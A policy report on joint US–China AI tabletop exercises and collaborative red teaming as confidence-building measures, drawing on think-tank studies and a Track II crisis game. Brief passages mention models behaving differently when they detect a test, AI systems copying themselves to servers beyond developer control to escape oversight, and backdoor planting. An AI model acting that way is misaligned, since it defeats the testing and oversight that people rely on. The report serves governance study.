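# Joint AI tabletop exercises and collaborative red teaming as confidence-building measures

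## Confidence-building measures and why exercises were proposed for AI

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes states more predictable to each other and so lowers the risk of unwanted conflict. Diplomats worked out the best-known ones during the Cold War, for missiles, warships and army manoeuvres. Since about 2019 researchers have looked for equivalents for artificial intelligence, and this report covers two of their candidates. In a joint tabletop exercise, officials or experts from rival states play roles in an invented AI accident or crisis and talk through what they would do. In collaborative red teaming, they share the work, or the results, of probing AI systems for dangerous abilities, failures and weak safeguards. Both are meant to make a state less likely to mistake alarming behaviour by a rival's AI system for an attack. Most writers on the subject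 have the United States and China in mind.

### How such a measure differs from a treaty

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the UN's standard definition of such measures as planned procedures that prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. Arms control is more demanding, and *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes it as agreement to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons. Confidence-building measures mostly leave the weapons in place and focus on information and behaviour.

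Voluntary confidence-building measures are easier to agree on than treaties. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, points out that these measures need fewer parties, and that a government unwilling to stake its full credibility on a treaty may still join a voluntary measure. The parties can revise or drop the measure, or start small and turn it into formal rules later. Quick revision matters for AI in particular because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

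The drawback of voluntary measures is that nobody can enforce them. Puscas finds that states react sternly when one of them abandons a long-standing voluntary practice, so some political obligation builds up over time. But she also notes that few states consistently submit the declaration forms under the Biological Weapons Convention, and that some fill them in wrongly, out of haste or because their agencies failed to coordinate. Governments also disagree about what confidence-building measures are for. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan held that they can complement binding rules but cannot replace them, while Türkiye wanted to give them priority.

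Each of the classic Cold War confidence-building measures reduced a particular uncertainty. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. It let a leader in a crisis ask what the other side's moves meant instead of guessing, and both sides used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the two navies and gave them a regular forum for complaints. A captain approached by a Soviet destroyer then had a shared standard for judging its behaviour. At Helsinki in 1975, 35 states agreed on voluntary notice and observation of major military activities. Troops massing near a border look much the same whether they are rehearsing or about to invade, and observers on the spot can help tell the difference.

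Later results have been mixed. In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre note that border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, though they probably kept the death toll down, because both sides generally held to the norm against firearms. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the People's Liberation Army refused to answer a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues collect several explanations from researchers, including that Chinese officers regard this kind of transparency as a disadvantage and that nobody in the chain of command wants to report bad news to superiors.

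### The dangers that AI adds

*Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that militaries tend to assume the worst about each other. AI gives them more reasons for suspicion. Shoker and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, distinguish three dangers.

An accident happens when an AI system malfunctions. Early-warning software is an obvious worry because it has almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so it might mistake an unfamiliar but harmless pattern for a launch.

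Inadvertent escalation occurs when people take steps that worsen a crisis without meaning to. In these cases, the problem lies in how leaders or operators use the AI system. Suppose a navy sends an autonomous boat into disputed waters and loses the radio link. If political leaders then decide to calm the crisis, the other side will still see the boat advancing.

Uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave can make the signals that states send each other harder to interpret, which can lead to unintentional conflict. If a drone fires on a foreign patrol, the patrol's government has to decide whether the rival's leaders ordered a warning shot or the software malfunctioned. It may retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge in the CNAS report that this is an old problem, because human crews also depart from what their leaders want. Autonomous systems add doubt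 about whether any human intended the action at all.

Shoker and colleagues use the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 to show how human and machine errors can combine. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 civilians on board. The ship carried Aegis, the most sophisticated anti-aircraft system of its day. By their account, Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a military aircraft, in a tense atmosphere and under a commander with a reputation for aggression. The commander of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but he assumed Aegis was more likely to be right and kept his assessment to himself. Aegis eventually showed the aircraft as civilian, but the operators stayed with the earlier identification.

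The officers believed the machine's answer that fitted their expectation of a hostile Iran and disregarded the one that did not. Aegis was not AI in the present sense, and so many human errors were involved that it is hard to say how much the technology contributed. People worry about the same combination of human error and machine output with AI, which would add speed and make the machine's reasoning harder to inspect.

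### From naval rules to joint exercises

Proposals for exercises appeared fairly late in this literature. In December 2019 Imbrie and Kania, also writing for the Georgetown center, proposed safety and security measures among the United States, China and Russia to correct misperceptions. They also raised the objection, repeated ever since, that cooperation on safety may make a rival's military AI more reliable and so let the rival field it sooner.

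Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, took the Cold War measures as a model but thought them unlikely to succeed unless states adapted them to present conditions. They argued that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until someone has experience of fighting with it, and that international dialogue might speed up the learning. Exercises are a natural extension of this argument because they offer a little of that experience without the fighting.

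The January 2021 CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre offers a long list of preliminary ideas, explicitly without advocating any of them. The list includes neither joint exercises nor shared red teaming. The closest items are talks between militaries, academic exchanges, joint civilian research on AI safety, and openness about test and evaluation (the checks a military or developer runs to show that a system does what it should).

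Their best-known idea is an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 naval accord. States would agree on rules for how autonomous craft operate, especially in the air and at sea, perhaps with advance notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. Such rules are attractive because a rival can watch how a drone behaves even though it cannot inspect the drone's code. The authors also acknowledged how such rules fail. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old law on stopping ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

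CNAS received a $100,000 grant to study the agreement in 2023, along with a matching donation from another fund, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The report also describes a workshop in Washington. A draft paper for the workshop identified a practical gap in the 2014 US–China memorandum, whose definition of a military vessel seems to exclude uncrewed ones. The day ended with a scenario exercise, although the participant list includes nobody from China. One participant guessed that the group had just spent more hours on the subject than everyone before them combined.

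By then the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop had put exercises on the list by name. In the proceedings, published in August 2023, Shoker and colleagues identify these measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT:

- crisis hotlines, to clarify who or what caused an incident
- incident sharing, meaning the exchange of reports on failures and near misses
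- model, transparency and system cards, which document a system's intended uses, its limits and the results of red teaming
- content provenance and watermarks, which help to trace AI-made material to its source
- collaborative red teaming exercises
- tabletop exercises
- dataset and evaluation sharing, for instance of material that helps developers train models to refuse dangerous requests

Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The 23 named authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Berkeley and several Western think tanks. Some participants stayed anonymous. No author gave a Chinese or Russian affiliation, even though the plan was meant for dealing with rivals.

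Exercises were proposed partly because the other measures have weaknesses. A hotline may work only if both sides already share some view of what is dangerous, as the balloon episode suggested, and the authors thought that tabletop games, red teaming and incident sharing could supply the evidence for such a view. System cards are hard for outsiders to check, and an adversary has reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do, so the authors wanted collaborative red teaming alongside them. They expected that in tabletop exercises each state would learn the other's emergency procedures and come across scenarios it had not considered. They also warned that even a simulation is hard to organise where trust is low, which limits the use of exercises between adversaries.

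In late May 2024 UNIDIR put a different list to governments. Delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored ten suggested measures, several of them split into two options, from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. These are some of the averages that Puscas reports:

| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
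| Exchanges between scientific and academic experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Sharing best practices for AI testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military-to-military talks on scenarios that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| New international mechanism for AI safety exchanges | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

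A joint tabletop exercise was not among the ten measures. The closest one, military talks about scenarios that may escalate, did well on both scores, while new institutions did badly. In her conclusion, Puscas recommends that states use tabletop exercises on concrete scenarios to clarify their positions. There is a precedent in cyber security, where a UN working group included tabletop exercises to practise using a global directory of contact points. Puscas treats the scores as illustrative only, and they don't show what the United States or China would accept, because the workshop's rules barred her from attributing views to countries.

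In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) still sees potential in confidence-building measures because he expects psychology and organisational behaviour to shape how people use AI around nuclear weapons more than the technology itself does. If he is right, it makes sense to hold exercises in which people can practise.

### Kinds of exercise and kinds of dialogue

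Writers in this field use "exercise", "game" and "simulation" loosely. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion that involves no real forces or systems and has no winner. In a competitive wargame, opposing teams make moves against each other, and rules or an umpire decide the results. Some wargames are also experiments. For *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington ran crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security, and varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This design lets researchers compare groups, which they cannot do with a single guided discussion. A live drill uses real crews, equipment or communication lines.

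Red teams test an actual AI system, so they do not need an invented crisis. With foundation models, they often try to discover what the model can do. Shoker and colleagues note that this takes little background in machine learning, so a chemist or a diplomat can contribute. Rivals who do not want to share a room or a model can hold a parallel exercise, in which each side runs an agreed scenario or test separately and the two then compare results.

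It also matters who takes part. Diplomats call talks between officials Track I, talks that mix officials with outside experts Track 1.5, and talks between non-officials only Track II. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS (2026). At Track I level, the US and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, with a meeting due that September, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026).

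In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre call Track II talks low-risk because they commit governments to nothing, but say this also limits the benefit, at least until some of the experts move into government jobs. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns of unintended disclosure, since experts who talk freely can reveal some of the AI capabilities their governments may want to keep secret.

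## How a joint tabletop exercise works and what those held have shown

A tabletop exercise needs little more than a room, a script and people who know how their governments behave in a crisis. In the 2023 workshop proceedings, Shoker and colleagues class such exercises as "training and education" measures. They expect players to find weak points in their own emergency response, learn good practice from each other, and become less likely to misunderstand each other in a real conflict, but they offer no evidence that exercises have these effects. Their warning about low trust applies most strongly to rival states, which also have the most to gain from exercises because allies seldom mistake each other's accidents for attacks.

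### From scenario to procedure

Organisers start by choosing a crisis. In one good candidate, an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and Washington or Beijing has minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. A group of US and Chinese experts described this scenario in September 2026 and urged both governments to prepare for such cases, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

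A realistic scenario for this crisis would need to include how a warning reaches a leader and how long the leader has to respond, details that a rival's intelligence service would most like to have. Organisers can omit these details and use fictional countries, but then the players learn less about the procedures they would use in a real crisis. A delegation may also refuse a scenario in which its own country's software causes the crisis. One way to address this is to run the scenario twice, with the fault on a different side each time.

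Next the organisers assign roles. Each government typically has a team whose members represent its political leaders, military and technicians, while a separate control group runs the script and decides the consequences of each move. In some games about advanced AI, one person plays the AI system and draws its goals at random from a set that includes harmful ones. When the exercise is between rival governments, the main difficulty is that the people who would make the real decisions seldom come. The retired officers and academics who come instead can describe how their government would probably react, but they cannot make commitments on its behalf, and their knowledge goes out of date.

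The control group then gives the teams news in pieces, usually called injects. In the nuclear network case, the first might be an alarm, the second a technical report pointing to foreign code, and the third a message from the rival government denying that it ordered anything. The two teams should get different injects because they would know different things in a real crisis.

In a game, the control group knows what caused the incident, but in a real crisis no umpire can certify that the software malfunctioned. If the script tells both teams that the incident was an accident, they will naturally look for a peaceful way out, so a useful script hides the cause from at least one of them. Each side also has to trust that the control group is running the scenario fairly, which is a reason to staff it jointly.

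Note-takers record each decision and what the team believed when making it. The beliefs are more valuable because the exercise is about misreading. Players speak more freely when the notes carry no names. The Hoover Institution (2023) at Stanford University told players in a US–China crisis game not to photograph others or post about them without their consent. The CNAS workshop that Founders Pledge described ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Such rules let players be candid but leave outsiders with little to check.

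In the debriefing, the teams compare their records round by round. Suppose one team took part of its command network offline to stop the damage and considered this a calming step, while the other team saw the network shut down and concluded that a strike was coming. The misunderstanding becomes clear only when the two records are read together. After a parallel exercise, each side can choose what to hand over, and it is most likely to leave out its most embarrassing misreadings.

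The last step is to write a procedure for handling the problems the exercise exposed. It specifies who calls whom, how soon, what evidence accompanies a claim of malfunction, and what both militaries refrain from doing while they check that claim. Experts outside government can only draft the procedure. Officials may hesitate to adopt it, because a rival could attack deliberately and then use the procedure to claim the attack was an accident.

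### The pilot-death scenario

Players in an unofficial US–China exercise faced almost exactly this problem. A former senior US official described the game anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (May 2024). The players used invented names, such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, one country's weapon hits another country's plane and kills the pilot. The attack was unintended and resulted from an algorithm failure, and part of the players' task was to prove this to the other side.

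They could not do it. The official recalled that the players quickly saw that nobody would believe such an explanation, given how tense relations are between the United States and China. People would assume the killing was deliberate. A military could show otherwise only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and making its systems transparent.

Even a prompt and truthful hotline message would fail in this case, because the evidence needed to make it credible has to exist before the accident. The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw that they would have to go into detail.

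The discussions that followed were detailed and sometimes uncomfortable. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined them around 2020. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both published their definitions. Even when the Americans used a word as plain as "system", the Chinese side might answer with "platform". In a session on acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected, he asked whether the result would be one dead American. The former official thought that he may have been joking.

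The group later discussed test and evaluation, and what should happen after an accident. Neither country would likely let the other's government lead an investigation into its military. The official's example was the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and which China would probably not let in. The experts therefore looked for standards that would let a state trust an investigation it did not control. The state would need some assurance that the investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed.

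American, Indian, European and Chinese experts finished a white paper on testing and evaluating military AI in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists the paper's 22 practices. For example, militaries should test AI systems in conditions as close as possible to real operations, identify in advance the catastrophic errors that could occur, and look for hazards again before moving a system to a new setting. The paper also recommends that governments and international agencies consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents".

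A fuller text of these practices, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), sets out what such standards might cover. They could define which incidents call for an investigation, whether it may go beyond the country's own jurisdiction, what access investigators have to secret information, what repairs must follow, and how much the state should disclose. The pilot's death raises these same questions. The experts agreed on the list but left the answers to governments, including on the hardest question of whether a foreigner may ever examine the weapon.

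DefenseScoop does not name the organisers of the series, but the date, place and subjects all point to a dialogue run by CNAS and INHR, a non-profit with an office in Geneva. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) describes it as a "US-China-International dialogue" concerned mainly with the safety of military AI. Its members come from 13 countries, Russia and India among them, and include retired generals, diplomats and people from private companies. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biotechnology in Thailand, which is consistent with DefenseScoop's report that the group it covered planned to discuss chemical and biological weapons next.

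The work may have begun under another host, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The Centre's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* came out of a two-year consultation among Chinese, American and other experts, and Shanahan remembered the group drafting a code of this kind when he joined. Nothing in these accounts connects the series with the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

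Everything known about the pilot game comes from the American side, and the official did not say when it took place. One contribution to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* confirms in general terms that experts from the two countries have kept meeting quietly to discuss subjects from terminology to confidence-building measures. Chinese institutions do sometimes publish the results of unofficial talks. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, summarises four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025.

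China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (June 2024) singles out simulated AI conflicts as an especially valuable part of past unofficial talks. But it appeared a few weeks after the DefenseScoop report and describes the talks in much the same terms, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Only the Chinese players could say whether they were really surprised or were being polite to their hosts.

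### Exercises without Chinese players

Americans, or at least people in Washington, seem to have played both sides in the other US–China games on record. At the CNAS workshop in 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran a scenario to test the proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. In the scenario, set in 2030, China is holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides are close to war and have large numbers of autonomous craft in the air and at sea.

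The players split into groups and worked out how the crisis might develop, depending on which confidence-building measures the two countries had adopted beforehand. This design is sensible because it focuses attention on the measures themselves. Founders Pledge reports almost nothing about the outcome except the attendee's impression that the exercise revealed several things to improve in the draft rules.

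The players included current and former US officials, military officers and experts from AI companies. Some of them had recently met Chinese counterparts in an unofficial dialogue and passed on what they thought China would accept. This information was useful but second-hand. The exercise could help show whether people in Washington thought the rules were workable, but it could not test how a Chinese commander would interpret the behavior of an American drone complying with them.

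The Hoover Institution has run its own US–China crisis games. One, described in its player briefing (Hoover Institution, 2023), is set in 2026 during a fictional crisis between the two countries. The organisers surveyed the players before the game and asked them to follow the rules even where these seemed unrealistic.

A journalist who joined a later Hoover game describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. In that story, which takes place in May 2026, an AI-enabled defensive system helps to push a crisis over Taiwan to the brink of all-out war. The journalist played a Chinese general. The senior figures on the Chinese side were a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists in a Washington conference room. (The Hoover Institution also held an event on AI and US–China crises in October 2025, but that was a public panel discussion.)

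A game like this can show how an AI failure might unfold faster than the people in charge can respond, and it can make that danger vivid to American policymakers. But the players also bring their existing beliefs about Beijing into the game. If they wrongly think that Chinese generals would treat any malfunction as an attack, they will act on that mistake and may leave more convinced of it. In a joint exercise, a Chinese participant can object that their side would not do that, which is a check that better scripts cannot provide.

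Exercises among allies can be much larger. In Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre holds every year, some teams attack computer networks and others defend them. Shoker and colleagues report that more than two thousand experts from 32 countries took part in 2022. They suggested adding foundation models to the exercise, and thought that UNIDIR could host exercises too. Locked Shields is a technical drill, so it is only loosely comparable to a tabletop exercise, but it suggests that governments can manage the organisational work when they want the result.

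No official US–China exercise on AI is publicly known. In September 2026 the two governments announced an official AI dialogue and agreed to set up the AI incident channel. Neither of the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions rehearsing the channel's use. Of the games described here, only the pilot scenario included both American and Chinese players, and they did not represent their governments.

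### Does playing a crisis change later behaviour?

The argument for joint exercises depends on people handling a real misunderstanding better after they have played through a simulated one, but there is little evidence that they do.

The pilot game is the best evidence available, but it shows only a change in what a group of experts worked on. According to the American account, the group stopped being satisfied with principles, moved on to testing and investigation, and eventually produced 22 practices. Other causes may have contributed to this change during the years of meetings. The game provides little evidence of how an officer would react to a real pilot's death. The American account also comes from someone who helped run the talks and has reason to think well of them.

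At least some of the Americans seem to have known beforehand what they wanted the game to show. DefenseScoop reports that the group used simulated scenarios and case studies to demonstrate that general principles would not help the two militaries in practice. A game scripted for that purpose can be persuasive without being a fair test of the idea. It is plausible that each side would disbelieve the other's explanation, as the players expected, but a different script might have given them independent evidence, such as a recording from the weapon, which might have made the explanation more believable.

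Researchers who use games as experiments face a related difficulty, because their samples are small and their results are hard to generalise. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares human experts with language models in a US–China crisis game, describes these as old weaknesses of wargames and notes that wargames have nonetheless long informed decisions about weapons, campaigns and foreign policy. Newer studies try to overcome these weaknesses by collecting much more data.

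Even a large sample only records the choices players make during the game. To find out whether they learned anything, researchers would have to question them again later or observe them in another exercise. An inexpensive first step would be to extend Hoover's survey before play. Organisers of a joint exercise could ask both delegations the same questions before the exercise, after it, and a year later. Language models might eventually replace human players when researchers want to run a scenario many times, but those runs would not train the officers who need the practice, because they would not be playing.

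A single game is enough to reveal that two delegations use "system" differently, or that neither knows which office the other would telephone. The players can fix such problems without knowing how often they would affect the outcome of a crisis, which one game cannot show. Claims that exercises build trust or make leaders more patient need much stronger evidence than a single game.

Sceptics also doubt that players from rival states say what they think. Players know that both governments will hear about the meeting, so they may repeat the official line or pretend to be tougher than their government would be. There is good reason to worry about this with military AI, because CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* describes a gap between China's public rhetoric on the subject and private reality. It argues that the United States knows very little about how robust the Chinese military's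 testing is. Reassurance from an academic at an exercise would not fill that gap in its knowledge.

Organisers have tried to get participants to depart from their countries' public positions, which is why the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue kept its consultation with experts discreet. Invented country names presumably also help, since a player can admit that Green-Land would panic without saying that China would.

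The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop replied more bluntly that every meeting probably includes somebody collecting information on the Americans, and that this is fine because the Americans want to pass information on and an intelligence report will get it there faster. This reasoning works when the purpose is to send a message, for example that Washington would not believe an unsupported claim of malfunction from Beijing. It works less well when the purpose is to learn how the other side would really behave, because people who know their words will be reported have good reason to choose them carefully.

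## How rivals could test AI models together without giving away capabilities

Players in a crisis game can only describe how their side would behave. Collaborative red teaming gives rivals test results from an actual model, so they don't have to rely only on each other's word. In the pilot-death game, nobody would believe a claim of malfunction made after the event. Such a claim would be easier to believe if both sides had seen the same kind of fault in tests a year earlier. But if a test is good enough to bring out a dangerous ability, the testers also learn something about how to get it.

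### From a shared worry to a repaired model

The parties begin by agreeing which danger to test for, but they may define the same terms differently. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop held to inform the British government. Its participants thought that people use even the term "red teaming" loosely, and they wanted a shared vocabulary and norms on whom to involve and how to share findings. The parties may disagree even more about what counts as "misuse". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out that China requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values, and few Americans would call it misuse to get a model to do otherwise.

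*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests a short list of risks that both governments could treat as technical problems: AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Choosing which of these to test can itself give away information. If one delegation keeps returning to AI-designed pathogens, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first country's models have become better at designing them.

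Next the parties decide what access the testers get. Testers might use the finished product as a customer would, or a version with its safeguards turned off. They might even receive the weights, the numbers that encode what a model can do, and could then keep a copy. Shoker and colleagues explain that developers usually add safety training after building the base model, so the public version tends to be safer. A rival who tested only the public version would therefore learn little about what an army could do with the base model.

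Then the testers probe the model with questions and tasks and record how it responds. Hicks and colleagues report that red teaming works best on known and medium-term risks and is weak on unknown risks and harms that build up slowly. So a clean result means only that the testers did not find the faults they looked for. Some models also behave differently once they detect a test. At an October 2026 event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace named this problem as a good subject for US–China technical exchanges, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

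Testers have to choose how much detail to report. They can state whether the model stayed below an agreed threshold, describe the type of failure, or hand over the exact inputs that caused it. The exact inputs help a developer repair the fault, but they also help anyone who wants to exploit it. IAPS describes a subtler leak, in which a team shares a lesson about testing that applies only to models above a certain capability level and so implies that it has such a model.

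Finally, the developer fixes the fault and the testers try again. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. Nobody can do that with an openly released model, because people have downloaded copies and, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, can modify them without the developer's knowledge. If a joint test uncovers a serious fault in an open model, the two governments could end up keeping secret a fault that neither can repair in every copy.

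### The argument for sharing safety work with an adversary

Shoker and colleagues observe that states dislike security agreements that expose their capabilities, and dislike even more those that limit their capabilities without a guarantee that rivals will do the same. States should be more likely to accept a measure that requires them neither to expose nor to limit their capabilities.

They argue that performance and safety are separate areas of research. Producing information about nuclear physics is a capability, while refusing to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure. Rivals could therefore work together on how models refuse dangerous requests without revealing what their models can do in physics. They add that commercial labs already publish some of their work on evaluations and on tracing AI-made content for this reason.

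The rest of the argument is that shared red teaming should be used to back up system cards. These cards often describe the base model, but outsiders can usually use only the later, safer version, so they cannot reproduce the findings.

The weak point is the assumption that safety can be separated from performance. Shoker and colleagues observe that a model's performance can improve with little change in its safety. It does not follow that safety can improve with little change in performance, which is what rivals need. The standard counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. This makes models safer, but also more useful for almost any purpose, including military ones. IAPS adds that safety research into the inner workings of models seems to have helped developers build models that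 handle longer texts.

Other safety work is fairly easy to separate from capabilities. IAPS lists methods for detecting when a system behaves abnormally, for keeping systems safe when they interact with each other, and for stopping them from seeking power, which may even make them less capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Rivals would have to decide case by case whether the same is true of an AI safety technique.

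Shared testing can help a rival check a system card, but not if the card describes the base model and the rival tests only the public version. It adds confidence only when the testers can reach the version that worries them, which its owner least wants to show.

### Cyber and biological tests, and the law on sharing

The 2023 workshop excluded cyber risks because the organisers thought the subject deserved its own forum. That was a reasonable way to keep the meeting manageable, but it left the argument untested on its hardest case. If testers find that a model can discover an unknown flaw in widely used software, they learn something about the model's safety, but they also gain a way into every computer running that software until someone fixes the flaw. A rival that receives the full report can use it to protect its own networks or to attack someone else's.

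Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to it, and few governments would give a rival that knowledge.

IAPS defends part of the idea by separating offensive abilities, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon, from evasive ones, which would help an AI system escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not control. Testers often have to use prompting or extra training to get a model to show an ability, so sharing a good test of an offensive ability partly shows a rival how to produce it. Sharing tests for evasion is less risky for a government, because it is hard to see how a rival would turn an uncontrollable AI system against anyone in particular. IAPS concedes that sharing these tests also carries some risk, since methods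 for measuring whether a model can act on its own may help people build better autonomous agents.

In biology, Shoker and colleagues propose that developers share collections of dangerous requests so that all of them can train their models to refuse. The collections would hold information that is public but sometimes hard to find. They consider it less risky to start immediately than to wait, because models might later discover new compounds, which would make the collections more sensitive. They also admit that refusals cover only dangers somebody has already identified. Another concern is that gathering scattered facts into one list makes an attacker's research easier.

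American law narrows the choice further. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations control the export of items on the US Munitions List, some of which have civilian uses, and restrict sharing information about them with foreigners. According to Shoker and colleagues, many AI labs therefore red team only with information that the rules do not cover. So the joint tests that are easiest to hold legally are likely to avoid some of the most dangerous knowledge. University researchers also have to check their partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which covers goods such as encryption software.

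### Which areas of safety research are safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues judge joint work by four questions rather than by a simple split between safety and capability. They ask whether the work would advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, whether it would help the rival more than one's own side, whether it would expose other sensitive information, and whether it would give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. They apply these questions to four areas of research.

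| Area | Example | Main danger | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems, or a partner hides a way to fake compliance | Check only agreed claims, and develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States bend the standards to their own advantage | Stay with established knowledge and avoid national security detail |
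| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computers | A partner uses them to build stronger models or tampers with them | Share general testing software and guard against misuse |
| Evaluations | Red teaming and joint benchmarks | Testers reveal how to draw out abilities, or gain access that lets them tamper with models | Begin with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

They judge verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas, but say rivals need not avoid the other two. Red teaming is part of evaluations, one of the two harder areas. They base these judgements on reasoning and a few historical analogies, since there is hardly any experience to measure, and they did not try to weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area. None of the 22 authors gave a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese team might well rank the areas differently, for example by rating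 data-centre inspections as much more intrusive than a joint benchmark.

Still, their analysis suggests that rivals could agree on what counts as an incident and how to record a test before they access each other's models. At the Brookings event in October 2026, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan made a similar case for what he called "selective sharing", which would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public.

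### The options, from least to most revealing

Two governments reveal the least when they exchange only test methods. MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese technical experts to show each other how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. Each side would then adopt what it liked for its own reasons, without bargaining over concessions. The exchange would still reveal what each side worries about and how skilled its testers are. It would provide modest confidence, because a government may have an excellent test but never run it, or may ignore the result.

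In a parallel exercise, each side tests only its own models. Detailed scores would still reveal how advanced those models are, so the two sides might exchange only a pass or a fail. Either side could lie about its result. They could reduce this doubt a little by first running the test on a model that anyone can download. If their scores match, each at least knows that the other can run the test properly. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on audits whose results others can verify, and on secure environments that keep the test data private. Once mature, these methods might let a state prove a result without revealing its model.

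Rivals can also test openly released models together. The models are already public, so the main thing testers risk revealing is their skill in drawing out the models' abilities. But this option is lopsided between the United States and China. Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, while leading American companies keep their strongest ones closed. American testers can therefore examine most Chinese models without requesting access, and Chinese testers have much more to gain from requesting it.

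The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies launched in November 2024 without China as a member, chose an open model for its pilot test. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, using software from two members, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. They found that small differences in how a team sets up a test can change the scores, so a mismatch between rivals' results would not by itself show that one of them had cheated.

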